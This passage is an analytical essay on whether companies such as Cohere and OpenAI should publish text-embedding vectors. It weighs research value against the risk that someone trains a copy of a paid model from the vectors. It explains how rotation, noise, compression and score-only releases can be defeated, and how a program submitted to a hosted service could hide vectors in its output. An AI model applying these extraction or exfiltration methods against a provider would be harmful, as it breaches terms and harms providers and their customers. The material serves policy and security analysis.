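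The rotation doesn't protect search quality. The copy's last step multiplies a list h by a table of weights W, and training brings Wh close to the teacher's vector t. With rotated targets, the weights QW do exactly as well, because

cos(QWh, Qt) = cos(Wh, t)

The copier doesn't need to know Q, since training finds suitable weights without it. Discarding the linear layer after training also removes the rotation.

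A copier can undo the rotation by buying a few clean vectors from the API. In the example, the copier buys the right passage's original vector, (0.6, 0.8), and compares it with the published (−0.8, 0.6). Only a quarter turn or one particular reflection could connect the two, and a second pair shows which it is. With D numbers per vector, the copier puts D clean vectors side by side in a matrix X and their published versions in a matrix Y. Then Y = QX, so Q = YX⁻¹, provided that no clean vector is a linear combination of the others. For Cohere's third-generation models, this takes 1,024 pairs, the same tiny purchase that defeats WET's secret matrix. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a matching result for separately trained models whose vectors differ only by a rotation.

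The copier can also train on the rotated file first and align the finished copy afterwards. Because the copy makes errors, no rotation fits every pair exactly, but a standard calculation, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the best one. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested it on seven open text models, with one model embedding the queries and another the passages. Search failed almost completely before alignment and worked afterwards, and the benefit levelled off at roughly 10,000 pairs. Those models weren't trained to match each other, so aligning a copy with its teacher should take no more pairs. At 74 tokens per text, 10,000 clean vectors from Cohere would cost about 7 cents, or nothing for a company that has already embedded its own documents.

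Rotation would be more useful for a retired model, because nobody can buy unrotated vectors from it. It would make it harder for someone who stole an old database to recover the database's texts using the published pairs. But Balestriero and LeCun point out that finer features of two sets of vectors can reveal the rotation between them without matching pairs, although the sets' averages and overall spread can't.

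Rotation also makes the file slightly less useful to researchers. It mixes the numbers within each vector, so they couldn't use the file to test how well the paid model's vectors work after being shortened or rounded to one bit per number.

### Adding noise

The provider could add random noise to every published number. Tests on image models suggest that this hurts honest users more than copiers. In one experiment in *Can't Steal?*, heavy noise cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the original model's vectors from 73.4% to 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten kinds of object. The accuracy of a classifier built on the copy fell only from 72.9% to 41.0%.

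Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, compared several ways of degrading an image model's vectors, which had 512 numbers each. These are the accuracies on a traffic-sign task for one of their models:

| Change to the vectors | Honest user | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| Keeping only the ten largest numbers | 48.7% | 63.4% |
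| Specially designed noise, at most 0.1 per number | 49.6% | 42.7% |

Only the designed noise hurt the copier more, and it reduced the honest user's accuracy by a third. It also required the provider to predict how the copier would train, and the experiment assumed that the provider knew the copier's settings. Dubiński and colleagues consider such defences impractical because they harm legitimate users. Ren and colleagues' recovery method weakens these defences further.

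Neither test involved text search, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 1,024 numbers in a text vector of length 1. Each vector moves by about 0.32, roughly the average error of the first LEAF student. A passage's score for a query shifts by only about 0.01, so most rankings should stay about the same. A copier trains on many noisy vectors, and independent errors tend to cancel. Over 100 similar passages, the average error is a tenth as large, while a researcher who looks up one passage gets the full error. Noise strong enough to spoil the copier's training would therefore probably spoil the search first.

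### Shorter and compressed vectors

Search engines already compress vectors to save memory. If a compressed version taught a copier much less, providers could publish it at little cost to researchers. The table gives the sizes for vectors with 1,024 numbers, like those in Cohere's TREC RAG release:

| Format | Bytes per vector | TREC RAG's 113.5 million vectors | Search quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
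| Four bytes per number | 4,096 | 465 GB | 100% |
| First 256 numbers only | 1,024 | 116 GB | Depends on the model's training |
| int8, one byte per number | 1,024 | 116 GB | 98% to 100% in one study |
| Binary, one bit per number | 128 | 14.5 GB | Lower, and depends on the model |
| Product quantization with 128 parts | 128 | 14.5 GB | Depends on the settings; Cohere reports 97% for its index |

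The int8 figure comes from Seputis and colleagues, who rounded the passage vectors of an open model and searched five BEIR datasets. The nDCG@10 stayed at 84.4 on Quora and fell most on SciFact, from 26.1 to 25.6. Rounding's protection against Vec2Text doesn't matter here, because the texts behind a published file are already public.

Rounding the vectors to int8 would make little difference to a copier. If the numbers in a vector roughly follow a bell curve, rounding moves the whole vector by less than 0.01, a small fraction of the first LEAF student's error.

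Vujanic and Rückstieß found that the output of their LEAF student models tolerates int8 and binary compression when the teacher's does, without any special training. A copier who gets hold of full vectors therefore also gets a model whose output compresses well. LEAF's students trained on full vectors, so the finding doesn't show whether a student can learn from compressed ones.

Binary vectors lose much more information. Each bit records only whether a number is positive, so (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) become identical. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a binary vector scaled to length 1 has a cosine of about 0.80 with the original and a distance of about 0.63 from it, twice LEAF's error. However, the copier could train the model to predict each bit as a yes-or-no answer. Bits from millions of texts show quite precisely where each number changes sign. I expect such a copy to search fairly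 well but to match the teacher's exact vectors less closely. Nobody appears to have tested this with text embeddings.

The closest experiment supports this only loosely. In *Embedding Compression for Teacher-to-Student Knowledge Transfer*, Ding and Lerch (2024) trained students on compressed teacher embeddings, and the students classified better than without compression. But their compression was trained to remove information that the task didn't need, while rounding for storage doesn't select what to discard in that way.

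Shortening is more promising for models such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which let customers drop numbers from the end of a vector. Releasing only the first 256 of each vector's 3,072 numbers would take 1,024 bytes per text instead of 12,288. A copier could use the release to imitate only the 256-number version, and would have to buy longer vectors to imitate the better, longer version. Researchers could also test only the shorter version. The copy would still be compatible with live vectors cut to the same length.

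Product quantization compresses several numbers at a time. *Solo* (2023) describes splitting a vector into parts and replacing each part with a one-byte code for one of 256 stored entries. If a 1,024-number vector is split into 128 parts, each entry is a typical pattern of eight numbers. To score a passage, the search engine first compares each part of the query with all 256 entries for that part and stores the results in a table. It then looks up the passage's 128 codes in the table and adds the matching results. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes the same use of lookup tables.

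The engine needs the stored entries to do this, so the publisher has to include them. Anyone with the index can then replace each code with its entry to approximately reconstruct every vector. An index that gives more accurate search results is likely to yield approximations that are better training targets.

Cohere's TREC RAG index is a release of this kind. If it searches as well as the company reports, its approximate vectors probably keep most of the information a copier needs. No one has published a test of training a copy from them, and few copiers would bother, since Cohere has also published the full vectors for the same passages.

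### Publishing scores or rankings

A list of the top 1,000 passages for each test query, with their scores, is enough for researchers who need only a baseline. They can recompute nDCG@10 and Recall@100, identify queries with poor results and test methods that re-rank the passages. For the 97 judged queries of DL19 and DL20, this would take 97,000 scores, compared with about 9 billion numbers in the passage vectors. Testing nearest-neighbour search would still require the vectors.

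A copier can still learn something from scores. Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers*, gave a student one query at a time with 32 candidate passages and the teacher's cosine for each. Their preferred loss depends on the correlation ρ between the teacher's 32 scores and the student's:

loss = (2/32) × (1 − ρ)

The correlation is 1 when the two sets have the same order and the same relative gaps. For three passages, a teacher might give 0.70, 0.69 and 0.67, and a student 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. The student's gaps are ten times as large but in the same proportion, so the loss is zero. An older loss, PairMSE, compares the sizes of the gaps and would push the student to move its scores closer together.

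This matters because a strong teacher often gives its top passages nearly equal scores. Dubovikov and colleagues trained two open embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and E5-large-v2, to imitate the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They used 8,899 queries from three BEIR datasets and tested on other queries from the same three. The students started with an average nDCG@10 of 50.6 and 50.0, and the teacher scored 60.2. They gained this many points:

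| Training data | Loss | Qwen student | E5 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores; candidates chosen by keywords | PairMSE | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Teacher's scores; a known answer and wrong passages the teacher ranked highly | PairMSE | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| The same scores and candidates | Correlation | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| The same candidates; only the known answer marked | Correlation | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Teacher's scores for its own top 32; no known answer | Correlation | 2.5 | 3.3 |
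| The same top 32; only the teacher's first choice marked | Correlation | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a public ranking file. A file without scores would still help a copier, because the teacher's first choice alone provided 65% of the Qwen student's gain and 79% of the E5 student's. But even with scores, the students closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap to the teacher. When human judgements were available, the teacher's scores added nothing on the three datasets. The teacher helped mainly by picking out plausible wrong passages.

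A provider's ranking file would usually be less useful than this training data. Cohere's TREC RAG release has top-1,000 lists for 1,677 queries, about a fifth as many queries as in the experiment. The experiment's training queries also came from the same collections it used for testing. When Dubovikov and colleagues trained on MS MARCO candidates instead, neither student improved on the three datasets, although they ran this test only once per student. Both students were already good search models, so the results don't show whether someone could build a copy from BERT using scores alone. The study also used only one teacher, which was an open model.

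A provider shouldn't publish too many scores, though, because a copier who knows the dot product of every pair in a set of texts can reconstruct the vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Maystre and colleagues give a bound on how far apart two sets of vectors can be, after alignment, when their dot products nearly match. If two sets of 1,024-dimensional vectors have dot products that typically differ by 0.001, some rotation or reflection brings them to an average squared distance of at most 0.045. For vectors of length 1, that means an average cosine of at least about 0.98.

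Someone can reconstruct the vectors, up to a rotation, from 1,024 similarity scores per text if every text is scored against the same 1,024 independent reference texts and the file also includes the reference texts' scores with one another. This takes far less data than publishing scores for all 39 trillion pairs of 8.8 million passages, which would be impractical. Publishing only a short list of top results for each test query is much safer.

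### Fewer texts, or no queries

A random sample small enough to hinder copying is of little use beyond teaching. A provider could instead publish complete vectors for a few small, specialised collections. The smallest collection in BEIR has 3,633 documents, far fewer than the 100,000 texts that Tamber and colleagues used to train their smallest copies. Researchers could run a full baseline on that collection, including its queries.

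There is some evidence that a copy trained on data from a narrow domain performs poorly outside it. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026) describes a student with 109 million parameters that scored 79.2 on SkillRet, the benchmark for the domain it trained in, slightly above its teacher's 78.5. On NFCorpus, a medical collection in BEIR, it scored 7.8, while general-purpose models scored between 31 and 39. On SciFact it scored 50.7, while general-purpose models scored between 64 and 78.

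The result may depend on the student. A smaller student with 22 million parameters did worse in its own domain but better on both outside collections. A copier would also learn more from several small collections than from one, so a provider should consider them together.

Leaving out the query vectors is easier, and Cohere has done this in its Wikipedia releases. This hinders someone copying Cohere's model because the model has a separate setting for queries. OpenAI's model has no such setting, so someone copying it would lack only examples of short questions.

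If the query vectors are left out, a copier can buy them very cheaply while the model is on sale, but after the model is retired, researchers can't buy them at all. A better compromise is to publish vectors for the test queries and leave out those for the training queries. The 97 test queries in DL19 and DL20 are enough for a baseline but very few to train on.

### Running experiments for researchers

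A provider could also keep the vectors private and run other people's programs on them. A researcher would submit a nearest-neighbour method, and the service would build the index, run the test queries and return the recall, speed and nDCG@10. This would also improve speed tests, because every method would run on the same machine.

The service has to limit what it returns because a submitted program can read the vectors and hide them in its output. Suppose the service returns the program's top 1,000 MS MARCO passages for each query. Each passage number is one of 8.8 million and can carry about 23 bits, so a list of 1,000 can hold nearly three int8 vectors. With 1,000 queries per run, a dishonest user could extract 100,000 vectors in 36 runs. If the service calculates the scores itself and returns only two four-digit numbers per run, extracting the same vectors would take about 31 million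 runs.

That restriction makes research harder, because researchers often learn most from the individual queries on which a method fails. The service could show results for a few queries, or staff could read the code and then run it with network access blocked, but either would add work for whoever runs the service. Researchers would also have to show unpublished methods to a company that might compete with them, and trust it to test its own model fairly. A university or a body such as NIST could hold the vectors instead.

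The biggest weakness is that the service may close. Unlike a downloaded file, a hosted experiment lasts only as long as someone pays for the machines. The provider could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to give the vectors to an archive if the service ends.

### Comparing the options

In the table, "untested" means that no published study has trained a copy from such a release of text vectors, so the entry is based on reasoning or on experiments with other kinds of data. The last two columns assume that the copier has no other source of vectors unless an entry mentions one.

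| Release | Research uses it keeps | Does it hinder a copy that searches well? | Does it hinder a copy compatible with live vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated vectors | Nearest-neighbour tests and baselines, but no new questions through the normal API | No (untested) | Yes, until the copier has about as many clean pairs as dimensions |
| Noisy vectors | Most uses, with slightly wrong baselines | Little (untested for text) | Little (untested) |
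| Shortened vectors | Most uses, but only for the shorter version | Partly (untested) | Only for longer vectors (untested) |
| int8 vectors | Nearly all | Hardly at all (untested) | Hardly at all (untested) |
| Binary vectors | Tests of binary search, and rough baselines | Somewhat (untested) | More than for search quality (untested) |
| Product-quantized index | Shared tasks, teaching and approximate baselines | Probably little (untested) | Somewhat (untested) |
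| Top results for test queries | Baselines and re-ordering experiments | Yes, mostly (untested from BERT) | Yes (untested) |
| A few small, complete collections | Teaching, and baselines on those collections | Yes, outside their subjects (untested) | Yes, outside their subjects (untested) |
| Passages without queries | Nearest-neighbour tests, and new searches while the API works | Somewhat, but queries are cheap (untested) | Somewhat, but queries are cheap (untested) |
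| Hosted experiments | Nearest-neighbour tests and baselines while the service lasts | Yes, if the output is limited (untested) | Yes, if the output is limited (untested) |

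## Licences, restricted access and vectors from open models

A provider can also leave the vectors unchanged and control who may use them, or point researchers to vectors from a different model. A licence is the easiest of these controls to apply, but it only works if it applies to whoever copies the model.

### What the file licences allow

Cohere released its MIRACL vectors under Apache 2.0. Anyone may train a model on them and sell it, and Cohere can't revoke that permission. People who pass the file on must include the licence and mark any changes. The licence grants no right to use Cohere's trademarks, so a seller couldn't present the trained model as a Cohere product.

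Cohere licensed the TREC RAG search index under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. A university could use the index to train a copy of the embedding model for a paper, but a company couldn't use it to build a product for sale. It is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adapted version of its training data and so has to carry the same licence. The licence's conditions apply only where the law would otherwise require permission, so if nobody owns the vectors, the ban on commercial use may have no force.

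Anyone copying a model needs the texts as well as the vectors, and Cohere's licence for the index covers only the embeddings. Microsoft offers the MS MARCO texts for non-commercial research, so a company that complies with those terms couldn't build a commercial copy from the TREC RAG release, even though the full vectors are under Apache 2.0. Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use. Among Cohere's full-precision releases, only the 2022 Wikipedia and MIRACL files are clearly licensed for commercial training on both texts and vectors, and they come from a model that Cohere has retired.

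### What the API terms forbid

The terms for buying vectors are much stricter:

| Terms | Training a competing model | Training an embedding model for use in-house | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Only for non-commercial purposes | Probably not for a business | Allowed if non-commercial |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Forbidden | Allowed by one clause, perhaps forbidden by another | No ban in the agreement itself |
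| Cohere, 2025 and 2026 | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden in the 2025 terms |
| Google, March 2026 | Forbidden | No exception | No ban in the additional terms |

OpenAI forbids customers to use its output to develop competing models, but it makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. OpenAI gives embeddings as an example. A company could therefore argue that it may copy text-embedding-3-large for its own search engine. However, a separate clause bans reverse engineering, including model extraction, and the exception doesn't apply to that clause. It isn't clear whether the exception or the ban would prevail.

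The exception seems to be current, because it is still in the version of the terms for US government customers, which OpenAI added to in April 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, dates the latest public version to 1 January 2026 on its page *OpenAI Business Terms*.

A customer who breaks OpenAI's rules on output could owe far more than the $88 the vectors cost. OpenAI may claim lost profits. Its usual cap on damages is a year's payments, but the cap doesn't cover wilful misconduct.

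Cohere (2026) forbids customers from using output to build or train a "similar or competitive" product. Its 2025 terms for cloud marketplace customers contain the same ban, with no exception for embedding models kept in-house. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit both using the service to develop competing models and attempting to extract or replicate Google's models.

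Cohere's terms bar customers from using its API for benchmarking, and bar direct competitors from using it at all without written consent (Cohere, 2025). The company applies a similar benchmarking ban to marketplace customers (Cohere, 2025). Read literally, these terms stop researchers from buying vectors to check Cohere's reported scores. The published BEIR files let them check those scores without an account, which may matter more to them than saving money.

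### Do the API terms bind someone who only downloaded a file?

A provider's terms usually don't bind someone who downloads published vectors, because a contract binds the people who agreed to it. A customer accepts OpenAI's agreement by clicking a button, accepting an order form or using the services, and someone who downloads vectors from a researcher's page does none of these.

Even an existing OpenAI customer may be free to train on a file of published vectors. The ban covers "Output", which the agreement defines as what the services return for that customer's own input. The vectors that Lin and colleagues published came from their own input, and OpenAI assigns its rights in output to the customer who requested it. The buyer may have broken a rule by sharing the vectors for a forbidden purpose, but that wouldn't make the downloader a party to the buyer's contract.

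Cohere has a somewhat better argument. Its *Terms of Use* (2022) cover anyone who downloads or uses its content, and forbid using that content to build a competing product. They also forbid distributing the content or storing a significant part of it, which would make little sense for a dataset that Cohere itself released under Apache 2.0. American courts generally require reasonable notice of terms and some sign of agreement. A person who found the file on Hugging Face and never visited Cohere's website could plausibly say there was neither.

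A downloader who opens a Cohere account agrees to the company's terms. A copier who downloads passage vectors and buys the missing query vectors from Cohere breaks those terms by using the API to build a competing model. The terms also ban benchmarking, which may be a problem for honest researchers, because the sample code for the TREC RAG index needs a Cohere API key to embed new questions.

Some legal scholars doubt that the terms are enforceable even against customers. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that copyright mostly does not cover model outputs, and that American courts may not let companies create a similar right by contract. They knew of no AI developer that had gone to court over such terms, although some had suspended accounts.

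### Does anyone own a vector?

Copyright in the United States requires some creativity, not just effort. The Supreme Court applied this rule to telephone listings in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work also needs a human author. An embedding model calculates every number by a fixed procedure, so a single vector is very unlikely to qualify. A provider might claim creativity in selecting and arranging a collection, but Cohere mostly embedded collections that other people had assembled.

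Cohere's 2022 terms assert copyright in Canada, where the Supreme Court requires a work to involve skill and judgement that go beyond a mechanical exercise. Cohere could argue that the skill went into designing the model, but no court appears to have decided whether that is enough to protect a file of embeddings.

The European Union also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and lets a database's maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. The maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent creating the data doesn't count. Computing vectors looks more like creating data than collecting it, though a provider could dispute this. The right belongs to makers based in the EU, so Cohere and OpenAI would probably need a European subsidiary that made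 the file.

Whoever wrote the text may have a stronger claim than the provider. Inverters can sometimes recover a short text exactly from its vector, so one could argue that the vector contains a copy of the text. Trade secret law offers the provider little help, because a published vector isn't secret and American law generally allows people to reverse-engineer what they obtained lawfully.

If these readings are right, a provider's contracts are its main legal protection against copying, and an unrestricted download involves no contract beyond the file's licence.

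### Gated downloads

Gated downloads restore a contract with the people who receive the embeddings. On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can require people to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading the files. The owner can approve everyone automatically or review each request. The conditions could allow benchmarks and published results while forbidding redistribution and the training of competing embedding models.

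Restricted access fails once anyone reposts the file. The provider can pursue the person who leaked it, but people who download the leaked copy haven't accepted any conditions. The risk grows with the number of users. In an invented example, if each of 500 approved users had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. At one in 100, it would be over 99%. Restricted access therefore suits a small group better than a whole research field.

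Automatic approval mostly collects email addresses, which a copier can make up. Manual review is a stronger barrier but also keeps out more honest people. Students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. Researchers at companies with their own embedding models would look like competitors, although many publish useful work on search. A provider may also have to refuse people in some countries, as OpenAI does for its API.

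The provider is a poor judge of who deserves access, because it could turn away critics. Cohere's *Usage Policy* allows exceptions for research that Cohere specifically authorises, or that follows its disclosure policy for security research. That may be reasonable for dangerous safety tests, but not for checking a company's benchmark scores. A university or NIST could review requests instead, under published criteria and with a right of appeal. TREC already distributes some news collections to people who sign an agreement, so search researchers are used to such terms.

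Someone would have to pay for reviewing access requests. That expense would be hard to justify for Cohere's existing files, because a copier could download them from a mirror site without applying, and honest new users would have to fill in forms.

### Taking the files down

Withdrawing a file stops new downloads from the official page but does not affect copies elsewhere. It also breaks any program that fetches the file by its old name.

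When GRB asked for Cohere's missing 2022 files, people offered only mirrors as replacements. A mirror may be incomplete or altered, and researchers can't easily check it without the original. Even a small change in how the passages are split could make new scores incomparable with old ones.

If a file of vectors is lost, researchers can buy the vectors again while the model is still on sale, if the terms allow their experiment. Once the model is retired, they may be unable to reproduce results that depend on the file. The loss matters less to someone copying the model, since a mirror with a few damaged rows is still good training data.

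A provider that withdraws a file could reduce the harm by giving notice and leaving the documentation online. It should also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so people can tell whether a mirror matches the original. The checksum would also help some copiers, but an exact match is much less useful to them than to a researcher repeating an experiment.

### Vectors from open models

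Researchers who don't need a paid model can use vectors from an open one. NVIDIA's RAPIDS project designed its wiki-all set of 88 million vectors to strain search software. The full set takes up about 251 gigabytes. This is deliberately more than a graphics card can usually hold, so developers have to compress the vectors or move them in and out of memory efficiently. Smaller versions contain 1 million and 10 million vectors, at 2.9 and 29 gigabytes. Each has 10,000 queries and their true nearest neighbours, so a developer can test a method on a laptop before repeating it at full scale.

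The set is less useful for judging search quality because it has no human judgements of which texts answer the queries. Its English texts are under a non-commercial licence, and the texts from Cohere's Wikipedia release are under Apache 2.0.

Nomic AI published another set in 2025. For *Wikivecs*, Duderstadt (2025) embedded every article in the multilingual Wikipedia of November 2023 with Nomic-Embed-Text-v2, an open model whose training data and code are also public. This took several days on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, and produced nearly a terabyte of data. The vectors are under the permissive MIT licence. Because the model is open, anyone can rebuild them if the file disappears, or embed a new question without buying anything.

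Duderstadt used the vectors to find subjects that one language edition covers and another doesn't. He reduced each vector to a point on a two-dimensional map and looked for areas with articles in only one language. In one such area, nine of ten Russian articles about scientists had no English counterpart. The method also flagged a group of English articles on biblical manuscripts as missing from the Russian edition, but six of the ten he checked did exist in Russian.

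Wikivecs would be a poor replacement for Cohere's passages in a search test. It has one vector per article, based on the first 512 tokens, so a search can't find an answer near the end of a long article. Duderstadt also left out the prefixes that mark what task a text is for, which may reduce search quality.

| Research need | wiki-all | Wikivecs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and index tests | Yes, with queries and true neighbours supplied | Yes, after the researcher chooses queries and computes their neighbours |
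| Comparing the subjects covered in different languages | Not designed for it | Yes |
| Finding the passage that answers a question | No relevance judgements | No passage vectors |
| Evaluating a model from Cohere or OpenAI | No | No |
| Repeating a published result for a paid model | No | No |

A researcher could fill the third gap by embedding MS MARCO or BEIR with an open model, but filling the last two requires vectors from the paid model.

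### Publishing only retired models

A provider could publish a model's vectors after it stops selling the model, when a copy would cost it little revenue. Researchers would get a permanent record and could repeat experiments that would otherwise be impossible after the API shuts down. The release should include query vectors.

The delay would be long, though. Cohere released its first embed-english-v3.0 vectors in 2023 and was still recommending its third-generation models in April 2026. If only vectors from retired models could be published, researchers would have waited years to check that model's scores, and customers would have learned the results too late to choose a different model. The organisers of TREC RAG 2024 could have managed with an older or open model.

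The policy also increases the risk to old databases, because a late release would supply the text–vector pairs an attacker can no longer buy. A provider could give customers a year to destroy old vectors before publishing, but it couldn't be sure they had checked their backups.

### Hiding the model's design

Tamber and colleagues recommend that providers start from a model that attackers can't guess and avoid exposing details such as the tokenizer. The evidence that a shared design makes copying easier is weak, so the benefit is uncertain.

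Cohere still offers the tokenizer for embed-english-v3.0 on Hugging Face, where the page showed 20,326 downloads in a month. Customers can use it to check whether a text fits the 512-token limit and to estimate the cost of embedding it. Removing the tokenizer now would inconvenience them without hiding anything, because Tamber and colleagues also based their guess about the model's origin on its token limit and vector length, which customers need to know.

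A provider with its own tokenizer can publish it more safely. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer for text-embedding-3-large, and outsiders still don't know which model that embedding model started from. But the design may not stay secret. Tamber and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which Carlini and others worked out the internal vector size of OpenAI language models by querying the API.

Starting from a private model is a stronger defence, but the provider has to train or heavily modify one, and outsiders lose information. If outsiders know that a model began as BERT, they can look up BERT's training text, check for its known faults and ask whether a new result comes from the provider's training or from BERT itself. If the provider keeps the model's origins secret, they can study only its outputs, which makes published vectors more useful to them.

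A compromise is to tell an independent auditor which model the provider used and publish the auditor's findings. That would help with questions the auditor thought to ask, but other researchers couldn't pursue their own.

### The case for openness

The main argument for publishing vectors is that it adds very little risk, since anyone with an account can already buy, for $68 or less, enough vectors to train a copy of the model.

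Withdrawing the files would do little to reduce that risk, but it would remove the easiest way to check a commercial product independently. Companies choose embedding models partly on scores that the seller reports, and Cohere's terms restrict buying vectors for testing. With a public file, a critic can find individual queries on which the model fails and publish them without asking permission. Others can then check the critic's work using the same vectors.

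Withdrawing the files most hurts people who can't easily replace them, such as students and researchers in countries where the provider doesn't sell. Cohere's own research arm, Cohere Labs, says in a policy for users of its models that independent and open machine learning research is "vital" to assessing the risks of generative AI.

Some copying also benefits the public. A compatible copy can keep an old archive searchable or let a hospital embed its queries without sending them to another company. Competition from copies may lower prices. A provider has no obvious right to prevent all such copying, especially if the law gives it no ownership of the vectors.

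### The case for protection

A provider has few ways to stop copying. Copyright probably doesn't cover the vectors, and the provider often can't tell a copier from a customer indexing documents by monitoring usage. It can still set contract terms and close the accounts of customers who break them, but anyone can get the same training data from a public file without an account or a contract. Cohere trained embed-english-v3.0 on nearly a billion pairs of English texts, and someone else can reproduce most of its search quality for under $300. If copying becomes routine, companies will have less reason to pay for that kind of training.

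The low price of vectors doesn't fully answer this argument, because buying them leaves a record that could support a lawsuit. The published file removes that deterrent for the people who have the most to fear from being sued.

A release is also permanent, and attacks keep improving. Cohere published its first files in 2023, before Tamber and colleagues copied its search model and Chen and colleagues showed how few pairs an inversion attack needs. A provider that publishes a file today accepts the risk from any attack invented while copies of the file survive.

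Part of that risk falls on customers, who never agreed to the release. Researchers who only want realistic vectors for speed tests can get them from an open model without putting anyone's product at risk.

### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides need to know how many people would copy a model only if the free file were available. If 50 people train copies and 45 of them would otherwise have bought the vectors, the file caused five copies. Nobody has measured this number. Supporters of openness expect it to be small because the vectors are cheap, while supporters of protection worry about copiers who avoid opening an account and are also the least likely to be counted.

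The two sides also weigh each group's losses differently. Extra copying reduces the provider's sales and may expose its customers' old databases, while withdrawing the embeddings deprives researchers of data and buyers of an independent check. The provider alone decides, and it may publish too freely when it wants publicity for a new model, since customers carry some of the privacy risk. It may later withdraw the embeddings too readily, since researchers bear the loss when their experiments break.

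The easiest question to test is whether vectors from open models can substitute for those from paid models. Researchers could embed the same texts with several models of each kind, run the same nearest-neighbour methods on each set of vectors, and see whether the methods rank in the same order. If they do, speed tests don't need vectors from paid models. If the order changes, developers who want their software to work well for Cohere's or OpenAI's customers have a good reason to ask for vectors from those companies' models.
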